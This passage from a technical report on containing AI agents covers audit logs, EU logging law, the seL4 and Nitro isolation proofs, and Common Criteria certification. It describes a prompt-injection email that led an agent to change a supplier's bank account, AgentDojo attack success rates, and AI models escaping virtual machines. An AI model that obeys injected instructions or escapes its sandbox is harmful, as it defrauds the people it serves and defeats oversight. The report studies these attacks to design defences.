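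Private data is a more serious problem. A detailed log of an office agent may contain customers' letters, and the log of the failing test could contain the secret key if the package printed it. Such data makes the log worth stealing. Keeping it may also conflict with European data protection law, under which organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

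Personal data is hard to delete from a hash chain because removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and stores it outside the chain, which covers only the decision about the call and a hash of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, and the chain can still be verified. An auditor can then confirm that the agent made a call and check what the system decided, but can no longer read what the agent sent.

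Zhao suggests limiting the independent record to the fields that a stated rule needs. This helps with storage and privacy, but somebody has to know the rule in advance, so an investigator looking into an unexpected kind of incident may find that a field they need is missing.

People to read the logs may be the scarcest resource. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the week of the Hugging Face breach. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 194 hours to read them, or nearly five working weeks. Reading the logs also doesn't help if nobody acts on what they show, as OpenAI's response to its June alert demonstrated.

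People are also poor at spotting altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and had twenty volunteers review the altered copies and the originals. Three people read each copy, and by majority they flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the originals as altered. The best of three AI models flagged 49 percent of the altered copies and 5 percent of the originals. Another model caught 85 percent of the altered copies but flagged 42 percent of the originals, and a reviewer would have to spend time checking each of those false alarms.

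Automatically comparing the record with a second one saves much of this effort, but the comparison needs tuning. In an earlier test, Dai and colleagues' script wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions they had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and adding more exceptions reduced the number of false alarms to one.

### The EU's logging duties

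The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

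Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change either period.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards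 that companies would use to comply.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants probably does, but one that fixes a failing test in ordinary software probably does not. These rules may therefore never apply to most of the coding agents in Wei's study.

None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. Read literally, Article 12 would allow a plain text file that the system's owner can edit. It doesn't require a second, independent record either, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the current practice of logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight.

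Technical standards may eventually require more. An international standard and a European standard on AI logging were both close to completion in September 2026. A draft internet standard for agents' identities already requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but it is not legally binding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also offers non-binding advice that organisations deploying agents should set up tamper evidence and protect their logs.

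## Isolation with machine-checked proofs in seL4 and Nitro

A log can show what an agent did, but not what its sandbox would have prevented. Finding that out requires examining the sandbox itself, most rigorously with a machine-checked proof. Two systems that can confine agents have such proofs: seL4, a very small kernel, and the Nitro Isolation Engine, a part of Amazon's cloud. The proofs give good reason to believe that code in one compartment can't break into another. But they leave out parts of each system, and they don't help if a developer puts a secret key in the same compartment as a malicious package.

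### How a machine-checked proof works

Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification covers every possible input, and it takes four steps:

1. Engineers write a specification, an exact description of what the program may do. For each operation, it gives a precondition, which must hold beforehand, and a postcondition, which will hold afterwards.
2. They write the code in a language whose instructions have an exact meaning in logic.
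3. They construct a proof that whenever the precondition holds, running the code makes the postcondition hold.
4. A proof assistant, a program for building and checking proofs, checks every step against the rules of logic.

Suppose a program adds two whole numbers, x and y, and stores the sum in one byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255. The addition works only if x + y ≤ 255. This is the weakest precondition, the least that must be true for the code to work. If the specification guarantees that x and y are both between 0 and 100, the sum is at most 200. This proves the code correct for all 10,201 possible pairs without testing any of them.

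Specifications for real systems have the same form but are much longer. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already running. The specification requires the system to return an error code meaning "already on" and to change nothing else. A tester could easily check the error code, but isolation depends on nothing else changing, which is much harder to test.

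A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks the proofs for both seL4 and Nitro. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that proof assistants typically let only a limited part of their code create a theorem. A mistake elsewhere in the code may make a proof fail, but it shouldn't let a false one pass. Isabelle needed only half an hour on an ordinary laptop to check about 250,000 lines of the Nitro proof.

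Code can match its specification perfectly and still leak secrets, if the specification allows the leak. Engineers therefore also prove that the specification is secure, often through a property called noninterference. Take two states of a system, s and t, that look the same to some observer but contain different secrets. They must still look the same after the system takes a step:

s ≈ t ⟹ step(s) ≈ step(t)

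Here ≈ means that the observer sees no difference. Suppose a machine has a public storage slot containing 0 and a private slot containing a secret. A program sets the public slot to 1 only if the secret is 1. Before the program runs, the observer sees 0 whatever the secret is. Afterwards, the public slot reveals the secret, so nobody could prove noninterference for this program.

If the malicious package ran in one compartment and the developer's key were in another, noninterference would mean that nothing the package can observe depends on the key.

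### seL4 and its capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only the work that needs full control of the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program, and grants certain rights to it. The kernel stores capabilities in memory that programs can't access, so a program can use the ones it has but can't forge new ones. The owner of a capability can give another program a copy with fewer rights and can later revoke it.

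In the failing-test example, Linux let the package read the key because the package ran under the developer's account. seL4 has no user accounts that give a program rights automatically. A package without a capability for the memory or service that holds the key could not read the key or send a request for it.

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several layers of proof. The central one is functional correctness: the kernel's C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. Further proofs establish that the kernel enforces three security properties. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation, confidentiality means that it can't learn data without authorisation, and availability means that it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. On some processors, another proof shows that the machine code behaves as the C code does.

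The first functional correctness proof was completed in July 2009. According to Heiser, it took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools. It contained 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, about 24 per line of code, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct, but the later proof about machine code removed that assumption.

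Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would roughly quadruple the work. This is a strong reason to verify a tiny kernel instead of Linux. AI may reduce this effort. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, though xv6 is far simpler than Linux.

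The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, though people have found defects in the unverified versions and in the parts of the verified versions that the proofs don't cover. This is the foundation's own account, but outsiders can check the code and proofs, which are open source.

### Which versions of seL4 the proofs cover

The proofs apply to particular processors and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. MCS, a version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems, can put a strict limit on each program's processor time.

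| Processor and version | C code matches the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, but not on the foundation's list |
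| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No |

The announcement is *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021). On 64-bit RISC-V and x86, the foundation's list also excludes the fast path, which is code that speeds up common operations.

Many servers and laptops use x86 processors, but seL4's proof for x86 covers neither the security properties nor the processor's support for virtual machines. A developer who used seL4 to run agents in virtual machines on an Intel server would therefore be using an unverified version of the kernel.

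seL4 on 64-bit Arm is more promising for agents because its security proofs include the virtual processors that seL4 provides to guest operating systems (Barry, 2026). An agent could run in an ordinary Linux virtual machine, and a flaw in that Linux kernel would not by itself give the agent access to other compartments.

However, the proofs apply only when seL4 uses a single processor core. A company that runs hundreds of agents on a large server would want to use all of the server's cores. Heiser describes a proof for a multi-core design as work in progress.

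### What the proofs assume

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that people still have to trust. About 340 lines of Arm assembly code handle tasks such as entering and leaving the kernel. Another 1,200 or so lines start the kernel, and the proofs apply only once this code has brought the system into a correct initial state.

The hardware must also behave as the proofs' model describes. Even if the kernel is correct, the isolation could be broken by a faulty processor or by an attack such as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses memory so often that nearby bits change. The proofs also assume that the kernel correctly manages caches, the small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data.

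Devices are another risk because some, including many network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that these devices are absent or behave correctly. An IOMMU is hardware that can restrict which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified versions includes the code that controls it. An agent that uses a network therefore depends on a driver and a device outside the kernel proof.

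The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long something takes. For example, traces that one program leaves in a cache may make another run slightly faster or slower. Sison (2026) describes work to prove that seL4 prevents such leaks, but notes that the x86 and Arm processors in an earlier study had no way to clear some of the state that causes them, so a better kernel alone can't close those channels.

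Confidentiality also depends on the system's configuration. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the first information-flow proof, listed the proof's restrictions: no direct memory access by devices, no delivery of device interrupts and no changes to the communication channels between compartments. The seL4 Foundation still cautions that confidentiality holds between the fixed time-sharing domains that the kernel schedules, not between every pair of programs.

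Recent seL4 releases include examples of flaws that the proofs don't cover. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a potential kernel crash on 32-bit Arm, which has the most complete set of proofs. The flaw was in cache maintenance, one of the areas that the proofs assume is correct.

For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs don't cover and fixed further problems, some of them relevant to security. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of these. The flaws were in the unproven code, as one would expect if the proofs work, which suggests that attackers will look there first.

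### AI agents on seL4

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built what appears to be the first system for running teams of AI agents on this kernel. Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, a program with its own memory and its own set of capabilities. A tool call works like this:

1. The agent's program sends the conversation to a language model, which names a tool.
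2. The program tries to call the tool over a channel.
3. The kernel checks whether the program has a capability for that channel and refuses the call if it doesn't.
4. If it does, the kernel delivers the call with a badge, a number that identifies the caller and that the caller can't change.
5. The tool does the work and replies.

Large tools can have a separate channel for each function. In Alhindi's main example, a team of agents pays a company's suppliers. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both, so neither can pay anyone alone. Agents give each other work through memory shared only between pairs that need to cooperate.

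The badges also help with the audit trail. Agents can only add entries to the team's ledger, which records the caller identified by the kernel rather than a name given in the message. A hijacked email agent therefore can't add an entry under the payment agent's name. As with other logs, the contents of an entry may still be false.

The operator fixes all the channels and shared memory in a file before the system starts, so the whole team can be analysed in advance. Alhindi uses Meta's Rule of Two, which recommends that an agent be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data, and change something or send data out.

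Each agent in the payment team follows the rule on its own, but the team as a whole does not. The email agent reads messages from strangers and passes text to the invoice agent, which passes it to the coordinator. The coordinator can see private bank data and change suppliers' account numbers. To find such cases, the analysis traces which agents untrusted text can reach, R(U), and which agents private data can reach, R(P). The team breaks the rule if some agent in both groups can change things:

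a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P), where agent a can change something or send data out

Alhindi tested this prediction with a malicious email that asked any AI assistant to replace a supplier's bank account. The request reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker during the test, because the company had already approved the invoices with the old accounts, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

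The fix was to replace the email agent with a small program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The request then reached no agent in any of 40 runs. This works when a team needs only a few fixed fields. An agent that summarises customers' messages needs the untrusted text itself, so its operator would have to remove some of the agent's other access instead.

### The AgentDojo results

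AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks and hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. Alhindi used its banking and Slack tasks and ran each of the 249 attack cases and 37 attack-free tasks three times. Both seL4 setups below showed every function to the model, gpt-4o-mini, but one gave the agent capabilities only for the functions its task needed.

| Result | Capabilities for every function | Capabilities only for the functions the task needs |
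|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The model tried 2,095 calls for which its agent had no capability, and the kernel refused them all. Moving the agent onto seL4 without limiting its capabilities made little difference, since attacks succeeded in 52 percent of cases on the ordinary version of AgentDojo.

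The effect on useful work is less certain. Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss. Some loss is plausible, because the model sometimes tries to call a function outside the permitted set while doing legitimate work.

In the restricted setup, the kernel stopped 233 of the 358 attacks that had succeeded with every function available, by refusing a call the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model didn't follow the attacker's instructions that time. The remaining 35 succeeded again, and 17 attacks that had failed before now succeeded, for a total of 52 successful attacks in 747 runs.

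All 52 used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to send money to pay a bill but sent it to the attacker. A capability for sending money doesn't restrict who receives it. Alhindi suggests adding a trusted program that checks the arguments of each call, much as the policy engines in other frameworks do.

In another experiment, a script replaced the model and made every call the attacker needed. This represents an attacker with full control of the agent, for example through a malicious plugin. The kernel stopped 181 (73 percent) of the 248 attacks that had worked without restrictions. The other 67 used only permitted functions.

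The choice of permitted functions probably affected these numbers more than the proof did. An ordinary policy engine that refused the same 2,095 calls should have achieved about the same 7 percent. The verified kernel would matter if an attacker tried to disable or bypass those refusals, but neither the model nor the script in this experiment did.

Alhindi also chose the permitted functions unusually well, taking them from AgentDojo's own solution to each task, and acknowledges that someone who sets up an agent before knowing its task would probably allow more functions. The 7 percent is therefore close to a best case for this method.

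### Parts of the agent system outside the proofs

The agent system itself has no proof. It uses a debug build of seL4 with MCS on a simulated 64-bit Arm computer, and the proofs don't cover that combination. Microkit, the toolkit that sets up the compartments and channels, doesn't have a complete proof yet.

The operator must also trust the tools, the device drivers and the program that turns the list of permissions into a system description. A relay on the host holds the key for the language model's service and has access to every conversation. QEMU, which simulates the computer, enforces the network limits instead of seL4. In the AgentDojo test, the simulated bank and chat service also ran on the host.

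The failing test would not run on this system. Its agents use MicroPython, a reduced version of Python, and their tools are small C programs, while pip, pytest and most agent frameworks expect an operating system such as Linux. Alhindi suggests running existing frameworks in a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4, with each tool in its own compartment. This would lose some of the fine-grained control, because the code inside the virtual machine would share the virtual machine's capabilities.

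A more general problem is that seL4 is hard to use. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system, network software or drivers of its own. It runs in military systems and in electric cars from the Chinese company NIO, but most successful projects involved its creators or hired graduates from Heiser's university. New operating systems built on seL4 may make it easier to use, but for a developer with a failing test, it is still much harder to set up than Docker.

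### SeKVM, a research predecessor of Nitro

Cloud companies already separate customers with hypervisors, but these are usually too large to verify as a whole. KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, comes with more than two million lines of code. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li et al., 2021) describes a way to avoid verifying most of it.

They split KVM into two parts. A core of 3,800 lines controls all access to virtual machines' memory and processor state. The rest, including the host's Linux kernel, runs with fewer privileges and must go through the core to do anything that affects a virtual machine. The researchers then proved that the core protects each virtual machine's data whatever the rest does. An attacker who took over the host's Linux kernel could still stop a virtual machine from working properly, but could not read its private memory.

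The result, SeKVM, took two person-years to verify. It works on multicore computers, and Li and colleagues report a modest slowdown on real applications.

Their work also shows why proving that code produces the right final result is not enough. Suppose a hypervisor needs to give virtual machine A a free page of memory. By mistake, it first gives A the next page, which contains virtual machine B's data, and corrects this in the following instruction. The final result is right, and on a single-core computer A can't run between the two instructions. But on a multicore computer, A may be running on another core and can read B's data before the correction.

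Earlier proof methods could treat the faulty code as equivalent to correct code. Li and colleagues developed a method that also accounts for the intermediate states. They found most of the bugs in their first version while trying to prove noninterference, after the code had matched its specification.

SeKVM's proof assumes that the compiler is correct and does not cover side channels. It also does not cover a virtual machine that reveals its own data because someone has taken it over, which includes the case of an agent sending out a key from inside its own virtual machine.

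### How the Nitro Isolation Engine works

Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its Nitro Hypervisor in 2017. It separated customers' virtual machines but also handled business logic, device drivers and other features, which made it hard to verify. AWS has now moved the isolation work into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed the hypervisor's direct access to customers' data. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names SeKVM, seL4 and another verified kernel, CertiKOS, among the engine's inspirations.

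The engine controls the tables that tell the processor which parts of the server's memory each virtual machine can use. When the hypervisor wants to give memory to a virtual machine, the process works roughly like this:

1. The hypervisor decides which memory to assign and sends the engine a request, called a hypercall.
2. The engine checks whether the request is allowed. For example, it must not hand over memory that another virtual machine is using.
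3. If the request passes, the engine changes the table so that the virtual machine can use the memory. Before reusing memory that belonged to another virtual machine, it erases the old contents.

The hypervisor still decides when to create or move a virtual machine and when each one runs. A flaw in that code could cause trouble, but the engine would still check the hypervisor's requests. Amazon Science traces this separation of decisions from enforcement to computer scientist John Rushby, who coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981.

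AWS wrote the engine in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The engineers used only a subset of it, which they call μRust, and left out features that would have made the proofs harder. They defined the meaning of each μRust instruction in Isabelle/HOL.

The engine became generally available in June 2026 with Amazon's first servers based on its Graviton5 processor. Customers can't turn the engine off. Amazon calls it part of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. SeKVM was verified earlier, but it was a research system.

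### What AWS has proved

The proof has about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 in December 2025. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four kinds of property:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality and integrity | Nobody without authorisation can read or change a virtual machine's private data |
| Functional correctness | Each verified hypercall does what its specification describes |
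| No runtime errors | The code never stops because of an internal error |
| Memory safety | The code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use |

AWS proves confidentiality through noninterference, with exceptions for information that a virtual machine is allowed to reveal. It also proves that each verified operation eventually finishes.

These properties don't yet apply to the whole engine. In the 2025 announcement, Mulligan described it as behaving correctly "for all operations", but according to Saidi's later account, the verification covers the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) also list power management, various utility calls and some of the code that handles memory faults and similar interruptions. AWS still plans to verify the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, and the component that delivers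 interrupts to virtual machines.

The proof's omission of device management seems significant because devices can often write directly to memory. A mistake in how the engine assigns a device could in principle bypass the separation that the proof establishes. AWS tests the unverified parts, but it can't rule out flaws in them as it can for the verified hypercalls.

The proof also assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. On some processors, seL4's proof about machine code removes the need to trust its compiler. The Nitro engineers instead run tests to check that the engine behaves like their model. Up to 192 processor cores can work at once, and Mulligan reports separate proofs, in other tools, for the locks that coordinate them.

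To guard against side channels, AWS gives each virtual machine its own processor cores, so different customers don't share the caches inside those cores. This is a strong precaution against some timing attacks, but the noninterference proof doesn't cover it.

An important weakness of the Nitro proof is that outsiders can't examine it, whereas anyone can download seL4 and run its proofs. AWS has published its general tools for reasoning about Rust, but at the June release, Saidi described giving third parties access to the engine's code and proofs as a plan. Until that happens, outsiders can't check whether the specification omits something important. Proof assistants can't find such omissions either, because they only check whether the code meets the specification.

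### What an agent sandbox inherits

Suppose the developer runs the failing test in a virtual machine on a Graviton5 server. The agent can use ordinary Linux, pip and pytest, so the proof requires no changes to the software. The table shows which parts of the sandbox benefit from the proof.

| Part of the sandbox | Protection from the Nitro proof |
|---|---|
| Separation from other virtual machines on the server | Yes, for the operations AWS has verified |
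| Linux kernel inside the virtual machine | None |
| Separation between containers inside the virtual machine | None |
| Rules about which addresses the agent can contact | None |
| Keys and other credentials inside the virtual machine | None |
| Record of the agent's actions | None |

As in an ordinary microVM, the package can still steal a key that the developer copied in. It reads the key inside the boundary and sends it over a connection that the developer allowed, so the engine does not block the transfer.

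A proof like Nitro's would not have prevented the main failures at Claude Cowork, Vercel and OpenAI either, because each occurred in a service designed to connect the sandbox to something outside it.

The proof helps most against an agent that tries to break the virtual machine itself, as some of OpenAI's models have done. In unverified software, an attacker who puts in more effort can expect to find more flaws. More effort against the verified part of the Nitro engine should not produce an escape unless the specification or one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. The attacker would have to look for flaws in the hardware, the compiler or the parts that AWS has not verified yet.

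To get this protection between agents, an operator has to give each one its own virtual machine on AWS. If a company runs many agents in containers inside one virtual machine, the proved isolation protects other AWS customers from the agents but doesn't protect the agents from each other. The same applies to microVMs that the company starts inside its own virtual machine, because other software separates those. A separate AWS virtual machine for each agent would probably cost more and take longer to start, so companies that run many short tasks have a reason to share one.

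## Independent certification under the Common Criteria

A vendor that can't prove its isolation mechanism correct can still have outsiders examine it. The Common Criteria, in effect since 1999, is the main international standard for such examinations. Laboratories have used it to examine several hypervisors and small kernels, including a version of KVM, the part of Linux that Firecracker relies on. But a certificate covers only one version of a product and the claims its vendor chose to make, and agent tools change much faster than laboratories can examine them.

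### How a product gets a certificate

Suppose the maker of a microVM monitor wants a certificate. The process has four steps:

1. The vendor writes a security target. This document states what the product protects against, which version and settings the claims apply to, and what the vendor assumes about the surroundings.
2. The vendor prepares design documents and other evidence.
3. An accredited laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, checks the evidence and tests the product against the security target.
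4. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, every certificate must come with the security target and an evaluation report, so buyers can see what the laboratory examined.

The vendor has a lot of influence over what the evaluation covers. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that when a laboratory finds a flaw in a feature, the vendor can fix the flaw or drop the feature from the evaluation. A sandbox maker could therefore get a certificate for the separation between virtual machines and leave out file sharing and the network filter, the parts that failed in Claude Cowork and Vercel.

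Assumptions can narrow the claims further. Two vendors GAO visited used a standard set of requirements that dealt with "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. Microsoft used the same set for Windows and assumed that every computer Windows communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security rules. A developer whose agent downloads a stranger's package from the internet can't rely on either assumption.

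### The seven levels

The security target also names an evaluation assurance level, or EAL, from 1 to 7. The table shows what each level adds and how skilled an attacker the laboratory must consider. The product counts come from Common Criteria's *Certified Products List*, with data into 2025.

| Level | What it adds | Attacker's assumed ability | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory tests the product against its description, if necessary without the vendor's help | Basic | 21 |
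| 2 | The vendor supplies design information and its own test results | Basic | 253 |
| 3 | More complete testing, and checks on how the vendor controls development | Basic | 97 |
| 4 | A detailed design, and source code for the laboratory to examine | Somewhat above basic | 383 |
| 5 | A design in a structured, partly formal notation | Moderate | 346 |
| 6 | A formal model of the security rules, and stricter checks on how the design and code fit together | High | 168 |
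| 7 | A formal specification and high-level design, with a proof that they agree | High | 5 |

Another 521 products have no numbered level, mostly because their certificates use a different approach, the protection profile.

Level 4 is probably the highest that a vendor can afford to reach with a product it has already built. For higher levels, engineers usually have to design the product with the evaluation in mind. Even level 7 requires a proof only about the design, whereas seL4's proofs also cover its code. But level 7 also requires tests by an outside laboratory and checks on how the vendor develops and delivers the product, which a proof about code does not cover.

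A level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how strong the product is. A sandbox with very modest security claims could in principle reach a higher level than one with ambitious claims. GAO likewise describes the levels as a reference for the amount of analysis and testing, and reports the US government's position that being on the list does not by itself make a product secure.

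The plus sign in a grade such as EAL4+ can also mislead buyers, because it shows that the vendor added at least one requirement from outside the level but doesn't show which. One release of SUSE's Linux has EAL4+ because SUSE added a stricter process for handling reports of flaws. ST Engineering's data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, has EAL4+ because its laboratory considered highly skilled attackers. The data diode's addition matters far more for an agent that might try to break out. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the OpenAI model that escaped from a virtual machine, seems much more capable than the attacker that level 4 normally assumes.

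High assurance levels don't rule out serious flaws either. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points to critical flaws in products certified at high levels, including some that let attackers recover private keys. In one case, known as ROCA, certified smart-card chips created weak keys using an unpublished method that the testing laboratory had approved. Researchers revealed the flaw in 2017, but the French and German authorities did not revoke the certificates. Germany held that it could withdraw only certificates it had issued on a false basis, such as incorrect evidence.

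### The products at levels 6 and 7

Only 173 of the 1,794 products, just under 10 percent, are certified at level 6 or 7. France, Germany and the Netherlands issued all of these certificates.

Many of the level 6 products in Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), a copy of the official list from June of that year, are chips for smart cards, from companies such as Samsung and NXP. The list also includes the kernel of Huawei's HongMeng operating system at EAL6+. The two products at EAL7+ are both data diodes, from Fox-IT and Arbit. France certified the three products at plain EAL7, and had also certified ProvenCore, a small operating system, at that level in 2019.

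These products do a few well-defined things, so their makers can describe and analyse them formally. A data diode would be useless for the failing test, because pip has to send requests and receive packages. But it could carry an agent's audit trail to a separate recorder without letting the agent receive data back through that link.

### Costs and delays

The available cost figures are old. Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, quotes a press account of what laboratories had reported, apparently from the years when the US still used levels:

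| Level | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months |
| 4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years |

In the 1990s some vendors reported spending up to $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to level 4.

The durations may not include all of the vendor's work. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Vendors and laboratories often disagree about how long an evaluation takes, because vendors count from when they decide to seek a certificate and laboratories count from when they sign the contract. FCW's *GAO* (2006) quotes a Cisco director who thought the process should take no more than six months but said 10 to 18 months was common.

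Staffing also limited the US programme. In the 2005 fiscal year, it lost about ten of the specialists who review laboratories' work, and training a replacement took one to two years. The number of products under evaluation grew from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006.

The evaluations did improve products. US officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation found software flaws and that the average evaluation led to two or three fixes. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had also improved how they developed software. But the programme had no figures on its overall effect, partly because confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories made the findings hard to collect.

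At the quoted prices, an evaluation that leads to two or three fixes costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per fix. OpenAI's automated search of Linux in 2026 cost about $1,300 per confirmed flaw. The comparison is rough, because the products and flaws differ and an evaluation also checks whether the product does what the vendor claims. Still, certification looks like an expensive way to find bugs, so its value has to come mainly from independently confirming the vendor's claims.

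### When a certified product changes

The certificate applies to the version that the laboratory examined. If the vendor releases a new version, it can ask for a full re-evaluation. Under the rules GAO described in 2006, it could instead ask for a check of the changes alone if it joined a maintenance programme and submitted a plan. The official list still shows maintenance reports beside some products.

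Even a security patch means the product no longer matches the exact configuration that the laboratory examined. Users should still install it, since known flaws are usually more dangerous than an outdated certificate.

Internationally recognised certificates normally stay on the official list for five years, and many American ones for only two. A product may be well out of date by the time its certificate comes off the list. Of 18 US agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that listed products were not the latest versions.

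On 24 February 2026, SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP4 received EAL4+, and the newer SP7 received a certificate with no level, according to *認証製品リスト* (2026), a list kept by IPA, a Japanese government agency. SUSE's *SLES 15 SP4 CC EAL4+* (2026) raises the question of why the company promotes a certificate for SP4 when customers are "already running SP7". Customers who wanted the deeper EAL4+ examination had to use the older release.

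Agent frameworks change far more often. Claude Code first appeared in February 2025, and Anthropic's documentation from 2026 mentions version 2.1.285. If Anthropic doesn't skip version numbers, it released about 285 updates to version 2.1 alone in less than two years, or at least one every two or three days on average. At that rate, if a laboratory took a year to examine one version, at least 150 newer versions would be out by the time it finished.

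Certifying only the boundary and letting the framework around it change would be more realistic. GAO notes that the laboratory may have less to examine if a few modules handle all of a product's security. The Nitro Isolation Engine and seL4 concentrate isolation in a small component, so they should suit this approach better than a large framework would. Shared folders and proxies would still need a separate examination.

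### Protection profiles instead of levels

None of the 186 American certificates in the official count has a level. The US scheme now accepts only products that follow an approved protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as an operating system or a firewall.

The change addresses several complaints about the earlier system of levels. Each vendor could write its own claims, so a buyer could not assume that two firewalls at level 4 had passed the same tests. With a profile, every firewall has to meet the same requirements. Profiles may also save time, because the laboratory doesn't have to work out from scratch what to test. Critics had long doubted that evaluations were worth the money. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro calls them no worse than other inspections but "not cost-effective".

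Other countries moved partly in the same direction. In 2012 most members of the international recognition arrangement backed a shift from levels to profiles, and new rules followed in 2014. Members now recognise each other's certificates only up to level 2, and treat higher ones as level 2, unless the product follows a profile that members developed together. SUSE's German EAL4+ certificate therefore probably counts as level 2 in the United States, although European countries generally recognise higher levels among themselves.

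Making certificates comparable may mean examining products less deeply. SUSE's SP4 also received a profile certificate in December 2023. The general requirements that Common Criteria lists for it mostly match those of level 1, although a profile also prescribes tests specific to its type of product. Profiles are also slow to adapt to new technology. The one behind SUSE's EAL4+ certificate dates from June 2010, before Docker existed.

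### Certified hypervisors and kernels

The June 2024 list does not include Docker, gVisor or Firecracker among its operating systems. They may still be certified, because the list puts some isolation products in other categories and a product may have gained a certificate since. Several products that do similar work are certified, including those in the table.

| Product | What it separates | Certificate |
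|---|---|---|
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP4, including KVM | Users, programs and virtual machines | EAL4+, February 2026 |
| Oracle Linux 7.6 with KVM | Virtual machines | Protection profile, March 2023 |
| IBM PR/SM for z16 | Partitions of a mainframe | EAL5+, March 2024 |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 | Partitions, typically in embedded computers | EAL5+, September 2022 |
| Huawei HongMeng kernel | Programs on a small kernel | EAL6+, July 2023 |

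SUSE's certificate is probably the most relevant to agents. It comes from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2026), covers extra requirements for virtualization, and is valid until February 2031. The title of its security target includes KVM. BSI also certified SP4 against a newer profile specifically for virtualization, on 27 January 2026 according to SUSE.

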